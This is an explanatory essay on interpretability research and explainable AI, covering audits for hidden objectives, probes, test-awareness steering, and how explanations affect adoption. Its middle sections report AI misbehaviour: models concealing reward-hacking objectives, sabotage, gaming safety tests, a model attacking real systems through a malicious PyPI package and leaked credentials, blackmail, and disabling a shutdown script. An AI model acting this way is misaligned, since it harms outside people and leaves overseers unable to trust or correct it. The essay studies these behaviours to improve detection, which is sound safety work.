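The case for readable models is therefore strongest for decisions based on tables with a manageable number of inputs, as many loan, bail and hospital decisions are. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems easy to justify, since a company selling a black box has a commercial reason not to look for a simpler replacement. It would also produce the up-to-date comparisons that the debate lacks.

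### Testing on subgroups and on shifted data

Developers can also look for faults without explanations. The simplest way is to measure accuracy for each subgroup. The tissue network was right only 9.2% of the time in the worst of its four groups. Hospitals normally record where an image came from, so a small table of accuracy by hospital and diagnosis could have exposed the fault that SpRAy missed.

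This works only if the developer thinks of the right groups and has enough examples of each. Delzer and Bender's validation set had two images in each of the rare groups, so the measured accuracy for each group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Testing on shifted data, such as images from a third hospital, doesn't require the developer to guess the groups. A sharp fall in accuracy shows that something is wrong, even if the cause is one that no saliency map reveals, such as a blur. It doesn't identify the cause, but explanations may then help by suggesting candidates.

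A developer can then test a suspected cue directly. If a map highlights a hospital tag, she can paste the tag onto images that lack it and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm their planted faults. This test is more reliable than the map, which may highlight the tag even when the network ignores it. Rudin writes that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed a network that relied on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which marked the type of machine. The 2022 experiments make that doubtful for a developer who isn't already looking for such a marker. A test on X-rays from other machines might have caught the problem.

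Any of these tests could have missed the asthma rule. A developer who checked the pneumonia model's accuracy on asthmatics would have found low predicted risks and few deaths, because the patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Data from another hospital would have helped only if that hospital treated asthmatics differently. The researchers found the fault because they could see how the model used asthma and knew enough medicine to recognise the danger.

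## Can looking inside a language model reveal unsafe behaviour?

Nobody can find a rule in a large language model by reading it, as the pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule, but investigators can examine parts of the model's internal activity. Sometimes they are looking for a problem nobody has described yet, such as an objective the model picked up in training. Sometimes they want an alert whenever a known problem appears, such as a request for help with a crime. After a model has done harm, they want to trace the cause so that the developer can remove it. An alert needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the problem. The other two uses are harder because somebody has to work out what the internal activity means.

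### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known test of such a search comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to find out what was wrong with the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to teach it to give answers people like. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and film recommendations. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and not to admit it. The model then exploited the remaining biases too, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. This suggests that it had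 learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

Three of the teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and failed to find the objective. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and analysis of the training data.

The result shows that access matters, but it is much weaker evidence that looking inside the model does. The training documents described the biases openly, so a team that found a few of these documents had most of the answer. Searching the data by meaning, which doesn't use the model's internal activity, worked well. The autoencoder also had an unusual advantage because its training data included the invented documents. The restricted group had only one team, so its failure may partly have been bad luck.

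In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Llama 3.3 70B the same objective. They removed the autoencoder's advantage by using a standard one that had never seen the documents. Questioning the model revealed almost nothing, even when the automated interrogator knew the secret. Two techniques that prompt a model to write as somebody other than the assistant also failed, although they had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original experiment.

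The autoencoder did better. One of its features became active when the model added a country's population in brackets, and also when it used needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. This would be useful to an auditor because it suggests that these different habits have a common cause. But the researchers already knew the model's objective when they picked this feature from the 20 most active. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical text, such as chemistry terms, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might well have ignored it. The researchers ran no blind test and say they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

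### Internal tools against better questions

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran the comparison blind and on a much larger scale. They built 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered the user in nearly every answer. Others were harder to catch, such as one that gave relentlessly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The models almost never admitted their behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, nearly 12,000 investigations in all. It could submit up to ten guesses each time and succeeded if any was right.

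The agent succeeded about 37% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tools raised this to more than 50% without looking inside the model. They used a second model to write many varied prompts and gave the agent all the answers. This exposed the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the tool prompted it to write messages as a user might, it wrote some from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and its answers to those messages revealed the flattery.

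Internal tools did worse than conversation on average but solved some cases that conversation never did. The most useful was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. In one group of models that quietly argued against AI regulation, it raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 88%. In another group with the same behaviour, conversation also failed every time, but a list of the most active autoencoder features on 50 ordinary prompts included "regulatory frameworks" and "AI safety policy". The agent then asked the model about those subjects and confirmed the behaviour. It seems sensible to use internal tools to decide what to investigate, and then confirm any findings by testing the model's behaviour.

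The scoring was generous, since an agent that made nine false accusations and one true one got full marks. A developer would have to spend time ruling out the nine false ones. Some tools produced output that identified the hidden behaviour, but the agent often used them too rarely, followed false leads, or mistook the behaviour for an ordinary quirk. A skilled person might have learned more from the same output, so the experiment probably understates how useful internal tools can be to experts.

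Human review improved the results of a purely behavioural audit. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations and summarised them, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor who read the most suspicious conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent had flagged the incriminating conversations for the other two saboteurs, but the averages obscured them.

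Nobody needed to look inside these models, but the researchers had not trained them to conceal anything, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The audit is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would notice a model that openly sabotages its work. The argument for internal tools depends on whether they help with models that don't reveal such behaviour in writing, and the evidence from AuditBench on this is mixed.

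### Alarms for a known problem

If investigators already know what they are looking for, they can use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one for harmful requests, researchers collect prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless and record the activations $h$ at one layer for each prompt. They then fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

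is close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones. Suppose there are only three activations, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and the fitted values are $w = (1.2, 0.4, -0.8)$ and $b = -1$. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up gives $2.4 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 1.6$. Adding $b$ leaves 0.6, so $p$ is about 0.65. A real model has thousands of activations per layer, but it has to calculate them anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.

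The standard version is called a linear probe because it computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. Researchers had hoped to improve on it with sparse autoencoders. A probe trained on raw activations might rely on a spurious correlation, such as the rude tone of most harmful prompts in the training set. A probe that used a few readable features from a sparse autoencoder, such as "asks for a weapon", should be less likely to do this and so work better on new kinds of prompt.

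Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 and found that probes built on autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. The linear probes performed very well and needed little compute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for other tasks where autoencoders might have an advantage, including finding spurious correlations and spotting badly labelled data. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results.

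These two studies share some authors, so they are not entirely independent, but the researchers wanted a different answer. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that promising results repeatedly misled the researchers until they tried hard to find a strong, simple method for comparison, and then the advantage disappeared. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any success reported for an internal tool without such a comparison, including the earlier and more exciting results for autoencoders.

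The negative results apply to detecting problems that somebody has already defined and collected examples of. An autoencoder doesn't need a definition or examples, so it may still suggest problems that nobody thought to build a probe for, as it did in AuditBench.

Even an excellent probe can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful requests, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. In a million requests, the probe would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A developer can use the probe to choose which conversations to give a slower, more expensive check, but accusing users based on an alarm alone would be reckless.

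A probe also doesn't explain why a model would help or refuse. It shows only that the activations resemble those for other harmful prompts. Barez and colleagues caution researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from finding information inside a network. A model might represent a request as harmful but not use that information when it responds.

Deception is even harder to probe for, because a probe needs labelled examples. Researchers can easily instruct a model to lie and record its internal activity, but that activity may be different when a model lies without being told to. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post from Google DeepMind by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic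 deception.

### When the model recognises the test

The most useful application of looking inside a model so far may be checking whether other safety tests still work. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its standard tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

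Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for the direction in the model's activations that corresponded to recognising a test. They then subtracted it while the model ran. If $v$ is that direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, the model continues its calculation with

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

in place of $h$. Researchers call this steering. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

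The true rate could be higher, because the steering removed only part of the model's awareness. It could also be lower if the disturbance caused some of the misbehaviour, so researchers have to compare the result with the effect of subtracting unrelated directions of the same size. Either way, a developer who trusted the 0% would have been badly misled. Observing the model's behaviour alone could not have corrected the error, because that behaviour had become unreliable. Here too, autoencoders did no better than simpler ways of finding the direction.

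### Investigating the 2026 security incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

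Anthropic's first report, in July, relied heavily on the chains of thought, in which Claude repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic therefore said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets believing they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

Several methods contributed to the new assessment. Investigators reread the transcripts, put follow-up questions to the models and analysed their activations. They also reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts after editing the evidence in front of them, which is the same idea as changing an applicant's debts and running the loan model again. The assessment covers three of the incidents in depth:

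| Model | What it did | What happened on reruns | What its activations suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded the malicious package | It carried on when the signs of a real internet were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous | Weak signs that its statements didn't match its internal state |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped on realising they were real | It usually carried on attacking | Weak signs that it rationalised the evidence to keep going |
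| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | It attacked much less often when given clues that it had no authorisation | None cited in the ratings |

The strongest evidence about Mythos 5 came from its behaviour. Investigators showed separate copies of the model single pieces of output from the incident, without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to take the output as a sign of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The model could evidently interpret such signs correctly, but during the incident it interpreted them in whatever way allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The model's activations supported the same conclusion, but Anthropic says they only "weakly" suggested a mismatch, and it would probably have reached that conclusion without them.

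The investigators also found no single root cause of the biased reasoning when they searched training data and earlier models, though such reasoning had become less common in newer models. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training brought the rate down, but this finding came from comparing models' behaviour, not from tracing a mechanism inside one.

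The internal evidence is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can dispute the company's interpretation of it, but repeating the analysis of the activations requires access to the model. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with wide access to transcripts and employees.

The incidents still strengthen the argument for internal monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that read chains of thought and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's statement that everything was simulated. A monitor that read activations would not have to rely on that statement, but the signs in this case were weak, so it is unclear how well one would have done.

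More such cases will probably need investigating. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, and these actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that, in this case, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access.

### From a suspicious feature to a cause

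Investigators have sometimes learned more from a model's internal activity. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview accidentally saw answers that it was not supposed to use, and submitted one anyway. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the model, features connected with rationalising theft and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. This suggests that the model represented what it was doing as wrong, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. However, a feature called "avoiding suspicion" might also become active when a model only considers how an action would look to somebody else. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

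To show that internal activity causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a 2026 experiment that found directions in Claude's activations corresponding to emotions. Steering towards "desperate" raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered the rate to 0%. This shows that something like desperation can cause blackmail. To conclude that it caused a particular incident, investigators would also need to find it in the record of that incident.

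Simpler methods can be enough to explain behaviour that looks alarmingly like self-preservation. Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Instead of examining activations, they first read the model's chain of thought, which showed that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation.

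### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues used the shutdown case as one example to explain a change of strategy at Google DeepMind. Their team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing a problem that matters for safety, trying the simplest methods first and judging success by a measurable task.

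The team blames part of its slow progress on measuring the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders rebuild a model's activations, but nobody could say how accurate they had to be or what a smaller error would make possible. The team learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent, because it was possible to fail at them. It still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but no longer thinks they deserve so much of the field's effort.

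The new strategy has its own risks. One critic, commenting on the post, argued that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Darwin having to supply one. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on an online forum, argues that work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and that if researchers judge it against behavioural methods that need fewer, they will keep the work that scores well rather than the work that increases understanding. This concern has some merit, but the record with autoencoders suggests that without such comparisons, researchers can spend a year improving a method without knowing whether it helps.

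Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components, but over the past year had shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research.

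The two groups' reasons differ somewhat. DeepMind's researchers were partly reacting to disappointment with their methods. Lindsey emphasises that the work is needed because models have caused real incidents that someone has to explain, and their written reasoning is becoming less informative. The two groups also work differently. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking final results but not for guiding the research, and his team's successes are a fair argument for letting experienced researchers work this way.

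### Could a clean result rule out deception?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for ambitious interpretability research in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Amodei argues that training could produce a tendency to deceive or seek power, and that a model might hide this tendency from behavioural tests. Developers would therefore examine the inside of a model, as doctors do with a brain scan, treat any dangerous tendencies with further training, and then scan the model again. Amodei cites the experiment by Marks and colleagues as early evidence for this approach and sets Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

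With 2027 only weeks away, no published method comes close to that. In AuditBench, the internal tools were less successful than well-chosen questions, even at finding behaviours the researchers had planted. The tools produced weak evidence when Anthropic's own specialists used them to investigate a real and serious incident involving the company's own model. Amodei's warning about behavioural tests has held up better than the rest of his argument, and the case of Sonnet 4.5 illustrated it within months.

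Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued the other side a few weeks after Amodei, in a post called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda's main point is that finding a sign of deception is much easier than showing that there is none. Current tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and a dangerous calculation could be in that part. Better tools may shrink it, but models are untidy enough that some of it will probably remain. Wiblin, who later interviewed Nanda, summed up the view by saying that the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough" to provide robust guarantees.

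Nanda doesn't conclude that the work is useless, because behavioural tests can't provide guarantees either. Imperfect methods can be worth combining if they fail in different cases. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and internal tools miss 50%. If the failures are independent, the two together miss 10%. But if the internal tools miss every model that the behavioural tests miss, the two together still miss 20%. Internal tools should therefore be judged mainly by what they find in models that pass behavioural tests. By that standard, the 88% success rate on models that conversation never exposed is more impressive than AuditBench's averages suggest.

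Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Amodei's goal was to detect most problems, and Nanda denies that anyone will be able to rule them all out, so Amodei's goal could be met even if Nanda is right. In practice, developers need to know what they can conclude when the tools find nothing.

Barez and colleagues begin their list of the risks of mechanistic interpretability with false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding. They warn that safety guarantees which rest on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden objective, and has a tool that never raises a false alarm. If the tool detects such objectives 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to

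$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%$$

If it really detects them only half the time, the probability is still

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5.3\%$$

A developer who thinks she has the better tool but has the worse one underestimates the danger almost fivefold, and may release a model she would otherwise have held back. If a clean result persuaded her to skip other precautions, she would have been safer with no tool at all.

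Developers can reduce this risk by publishing how often their tools find planted problems whenever they report that the tools found none in a model. That figure may overstate how well the tools work. Researchers plant objectives by training a model on a narrow set of documents or conversations, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually over months of ordinary training. Nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models to test the tools on.

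## Do explanations increase the adoption of AI and the market for it?

Companies have a commercial reason, as well as a safety one, to explain their AI systems. The usual argument is that explanations make people trust a system, trust makes them use it more, and more use increases sales or profit. Each step can fail on its own. For example, people may say they trust a system and then ignore it, or a company may attract users to a version that earns it less money.

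### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). The estimate is precise, but the relationship is weak. Differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust (0.196 squared).

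Results also varied a lot between studies, and about 78% of that variation was not due to sampling error. The reported spread implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, depending on the system and the users. A company can't tell from the average how strong the correlation would be for its own product. The analysis mostly covers predictive models rather than generative AI, and about two thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires.

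A correlation does not show that explanations cause trust either, because somebody who likes a system may rate it as both trustworthy and easy to understand. In *Explanation matters*, Hamm, Klesel and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in which people tried to spot forged signatures with help from an AI system. One group also saw explanations based on Shapley values, which made the system seem only slightly more explainable. People who found the system more explainable trusted it much more and thought it more useful, but their ratings of explainability were also related to "hedonic factors", roughly how pleasant the system was to use. A questionnaire could therefore show a strong link between explainability and trust even if adding explanations to the product would change very little.

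Carter and Hersh (2022), in *Explainable AI Helps Bridge the AI Skills Gap*, showed 685 staff at a large bank a dashboard that predicted whether a loan's final disbursement would be late. Some managers and analysts, chosen at random, also saw Shapley breakdowns of each prediction and measures of the model's performance. Staff who saw the explanations tended to rate the predictions as more useful but felt they understood them less. Perhaps a chart with a dozen bars makes people realise how complicated the model is, while also convincing them that serious work went into it.

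Senior managers and people unfamiliar with AI trusted the predictions least. An earlier abstract of *Will AI Accelerate the Intra-Firm Digital Divide?* reported that explanations made these groups 5 to 7 times more likely to trust the predictions, although trust among all staff rose by only 4.5%. The later version reports only "some evidence" that reluctant groups respond more strongly, which is the safer claim to rely on. Both versions describe what staff thought after viewing the dashboard, not whether they went on to use it.

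If explanations affect use only through trust, their effect on use is likely to be smaller than their effect on trust. In an experiment described earlier, people's stated reliance on an AI system had a correlation of about 0.4 with how often they followed its advice. If trust and use were related that strongly, a correlation of 0.2 between explanations and trust would imply a correlation of about 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 between explanations and use. Explanations would then account for less than 1% of the variation in use. But explanations could also affect use directly, so researchers need to measure use itself.

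### An adviser at a lemonade stand

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) used an online game in which 449 people ran a lemonade stand for two weeks. Each day, players saw the weather forecast and the price of lemons and decided how many cups to make. They then saw an adviser's recommendation and could switch to it. The quality of the advice was the same for everyone, but five groups were told different things about it. One group was told that it came from a human expert, and the other four that it came from an algorithm. Of those four, the first got no explanation, and the second read that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands. The third read the same sentence with a mention of the player's own sales and market demand added, and the fourth read it with the words "with 90 percent certainty" added.

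On the first day, 73% of players who saw the certainty figure took the advice, compared with an average of 57% for the other labels on the algorithm. After several days of perfect advice, about 85% of all players were taking it, and the label made little difference. People apparently don't need an explanation for advice once they can see that it works.

The researchers then made the adviser recommend ten cups on a day when nobody wanted any. The next day, adoption fell by 41% among players who had no explanation, but by only 21% among those who saw the certainty figure and 16% among those who read about their own sales and market demand. When players later had to name a price for the advice, those with explanations offered 1.77 game coins on average and those without offered 1.01. The difference was 76.5%, but only about a cent and a half in real money, since a coin was worth two cents. Explanations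 made no clear difference to how many people kept the advice once it was no longer free.

The evidence is statistically fairly weak, because several of the main differences only just reached significance and the researchers made many comparisons. A feature that explained nothing had a much larger effect. Adoption rose from 66% to 94% when players could let the adviser decide for them without seeing its recommendation.

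Adoption figures also do not measure whether explanations are faithful. In this experiment, the perfect advice was simply that day's actual demand, which the game already had. No algorithm had worked it out from years of sales data, so the explanations were not faithful to anything, but they still helped to keep customers after a failure. Staying was the right choice in this game because the adviser went back to being perfect. If a real adviser failed because of a lasting fault, the same explanation would help to keep people following bad advice.

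### Tapestry's two algorithms

The best-known evidence that explanations can reduce use comes from a study of employees at a fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each shop (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

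For half of the decisions, employees got a recommendation from an algorithm they could easily read, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that found patterns in 16 weeks of sales and accounted for promotions and holidays. Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with employees' first judgements. Employees accepted the complex model's advice more often and did better with it. When they overruled the readable algorithm, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less money.

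The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 people at the company, ten of whom made these decisions. They concluded that employees engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting". Suppose a shop sold 10, 20 and then 30 handbags in the last three weeks, and the algorithm gives these weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. It forecasts 2 + 6 + 15 = 23 bags. An employee who sees this calculation can easily come up with a reason why 23 is wrong, for example that last week's figure was a fluke. Sometimes she will be right, but she could come up with such a reason for almost any number. Employees had no basis for such reasons with the complex model, so they were more inclined to accept its answer.

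This explanation is plausible, but the two algorithms differed in more than readability. The simple one ignored holidays and promotions, so an employee who raised its forecast just before Christmas would have been correcting a real omission. Some of the extra overruling could have been sensible rather than overconfident. DeStefano and colleagues partly address this by comparing the algorithms where they performed similarly. Overruling the simple one still hurt sales there, so employees' corrections can't have been very good on average. But algorithms with similar average performance can make different mistakes, and employees may have overruled the simple one more often because its mistakes were easier to predict.

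The other difference, which is harder to dismiss, is that employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex model. In the interviews, this emerged as a reason to trust the model when they were unsure. The researchers attribute its higher acceptance to the colleagues' involvement combined with the fact that nobody could question its reasoning. The experiment shows that employees can accept an unreadable algorithm more than a readable one, which refutes the idea that readability guarantees acceptance. But because colleagues' involvement also differed, it doesn't show how much of the gap was due to readability. A company could find out by giving all its employees the same algorithm, showing the formula to a random half, and separately telling a random half that colleagues had helped to build it.

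Acceptance of the algorithm also counts as a success in Tapestry's results because employees' changes mostly made things worse. If the algorithm were faulty, a company would want its staff to overrule it.

### Explaining the goal instead of the algorithm

The clothing retailer Zara had a similar problem and tried a different solution. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines the retailer's system for recommending clearance prices. A pilot in 2008 had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, so Zara expected managers to follow the recommendations willingly. In winter 2010, however, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61.0% of them, and managers of franchises followed only 46.4%. Many still used their old rule of cutting the price of anything that seemed unlikely to sell out. The system was designed to maximise revenue, which sometimes meant keeping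 prices up and leaving some stock unsold.

Zara first showed managers a revenue score, which compared clearance revenue with the value of the stock at full price. This made no clear difference. A year later, Zara added each manager's score from the same week of the previous year next to the current one. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers of Zara's own shops. Revenue scores also improved.

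Zara made the change for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. The franchise managers who had followed the system least improved by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most fell by 4.7. Part of this pattern could be chance, since unusually high and low figures tend to move back towards the average. Still, the first change is a useful comparison because it suggests that adding a number or reminding managers about the system was not enough.

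Neither change explained how the system worked out a price. Zara only made it easier for managers to see whether they were meeting the goal the system was designed for. The result may differ from Tapestry's because Tapestry's employees had a formula they could argue with, while Zara's managers saw a comparison with last year that gave them a reason to doubt their old rule.

### What does a readable rule cost?

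A company may also earn less from a readable algorithm than from an unreadable one, even if everybody follows the readable one. In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) calculated the loss for a retailer that sold mainly electronics. In a 2003 trial, the retailer had mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers. Because the recipients were random, Zhang could estimate how much profit any rule for choosing them would have made.

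Zhang assumed that the retailer kept 45% of each sale and that mailing a coupon cost $0.37. A coupon is then profitable if it raises a customer's expected spending by more than $0.37 / 0.45 = $0.82. The average increase was $2.68, so mailing everyone was already profitable, and the aim was to leave out customers whose expected spending would rise by less than $0.82.

For the readable version, Zhang looked for the most profitable rule that fits into one sentence. A program tried every available clause, such as "spent more than most people last Christmas", and kept the best one. It then looked for the best second clause to join to it with "and", "or" or "either but not both", and then for a third. In plain terms, the resulting rule was to mail customers who spent a lot around Christmas but not in spring, or who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. Here is how it compares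 with other ways of choosing, on customers that Zhang had kept aside for testing:

| How the retailer chooses who gets a coupon | Profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Mails everyone | $2.42 |
| Lasso, a formula that adds up a limited number of inputs | $2.70 |
| Causal forest, a large set of decision trees | $2.78 |
| Readable rule with three clauses | about $2.80 |
| Neural network trained directly to maximise profit | $3.03 |

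The readable rule earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the neural network, but 38 cents more than mailing everyone. It also did about as well as the causal forest, which many economists and marketers use. A retailer could therefore lose about as much by choosing the wrong black-box method as by choosing a readable rule.

A small percentage can still be a lot of money. For a company with 10 million customers, 23 cents each comes to $2.3 million for the month. Zhang compares this with a $20 million fine for breaking a legal duty to explain. If the chance of enforcement is 10%, the expected fine is $2 million, which is less than $2.3 million, so a company might prefer to risk the fine.

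Zhang also found that a company should learn its rule directly from the data instead of training it to imitate a black box. Imitation copies the black box's mistakes, while the direct method selects the rule that earns the most. This supports Rudin's case for building readable models from the start, but Zhang's result is less favourable to Rudin's claim that such models need not be less accurate.

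The 7.5% leaves out how customers would have responded to the rule, because none of them saw it. They might have bought more from a shop that told them how it hands out coupons. They might also have exploited the rule, for example by putting off buying a new fridge if they knew that spring purchases counted against them. The figure also comes from one promotion by one retailer more than twenty years ago, so it is better treated as an example than as a general estimate of what is lost by making a rule readable.

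### Two companies competing on explanations

Even if explanations cost nothing, they could change how companies compete. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, analyse this with a mathematical model of two lenders that use AI. Each chooses the quality of its product and its price, and a regulator chooses how much the lenders should explain. A customer who borrows from one of the lenders gets this much value:

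$$\text{value} = V + \theta q - p - t\,d\,(1-\xi)$$

Here $V$ is the basic value of getting a loan, $q$ is the lender's quality, $\theta$ is how much this customer cares about quality, and $p$ is the lender's price. The last term is the customer's loss from a poor explanation. Lenders can explain in different ways, such as attributions or counterfactuals, and $d$ is the distance between the kind this customer needs and the kind the lender uses. The lender's level of explanation, $\xi$, runs from 0 for none to 1 for full, and $t$ sets how much a bad match matters.

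Suppose $t = 10$, the lenders are at 0 and 1, the two ends of the scale, and a customer is at 0.2. With no explanations, the mismatch costs her 2 at the first lender and 8 at the second. The first lender can therefore charge her up to 6 more than an equally good rival before she leaves. If both explain half of each decision, the costs fall to 1 and 4, and the advantage falls to 3. With full explanations, the advantage disappears and the lenders can compete only on quality and price.

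This is good for customers if prices fall and nothing else changes, but lenders may also change quality in response. In the equilibrium that Mohammadi and colleagues derive for a market divided by quality, one lender offers good quality at a high price, while the other charges half as much and offers the lowest quality the model allows. They conclude that compulsory full explanation can leave both firms and consumers worse off. When explanation is optional, lenders can differ in how much they explain, which helps them avoid price wars and gives customers a more varied choice. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that compulsory explanation often makes society better off, so they mainly argue against assuming that the fullest explanation is always best.

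The result depends on some debatable assumptions. One is that explanations are free and don't reduce accuracy, which is reasonable for a post hoc method such as SHAP but not for Zhang's readable rule. The formula also makes the lenders most different when neither explains anything, because the mismatch term is largest then. It is hard to see why a customer would prefer one lender's style of explanation if she never receives an explanation.

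The model's most important assumption for the question of adoption is that every customer buys from one of the two lenders. In the model, explanations can therefore move customers between lenders but can't bring in anyone who would otherwise have avoided AI. Because the model fixes the size of the market, its results aren't evidence against the claim that explanations enlarge it.

### Do buyers want explanations?

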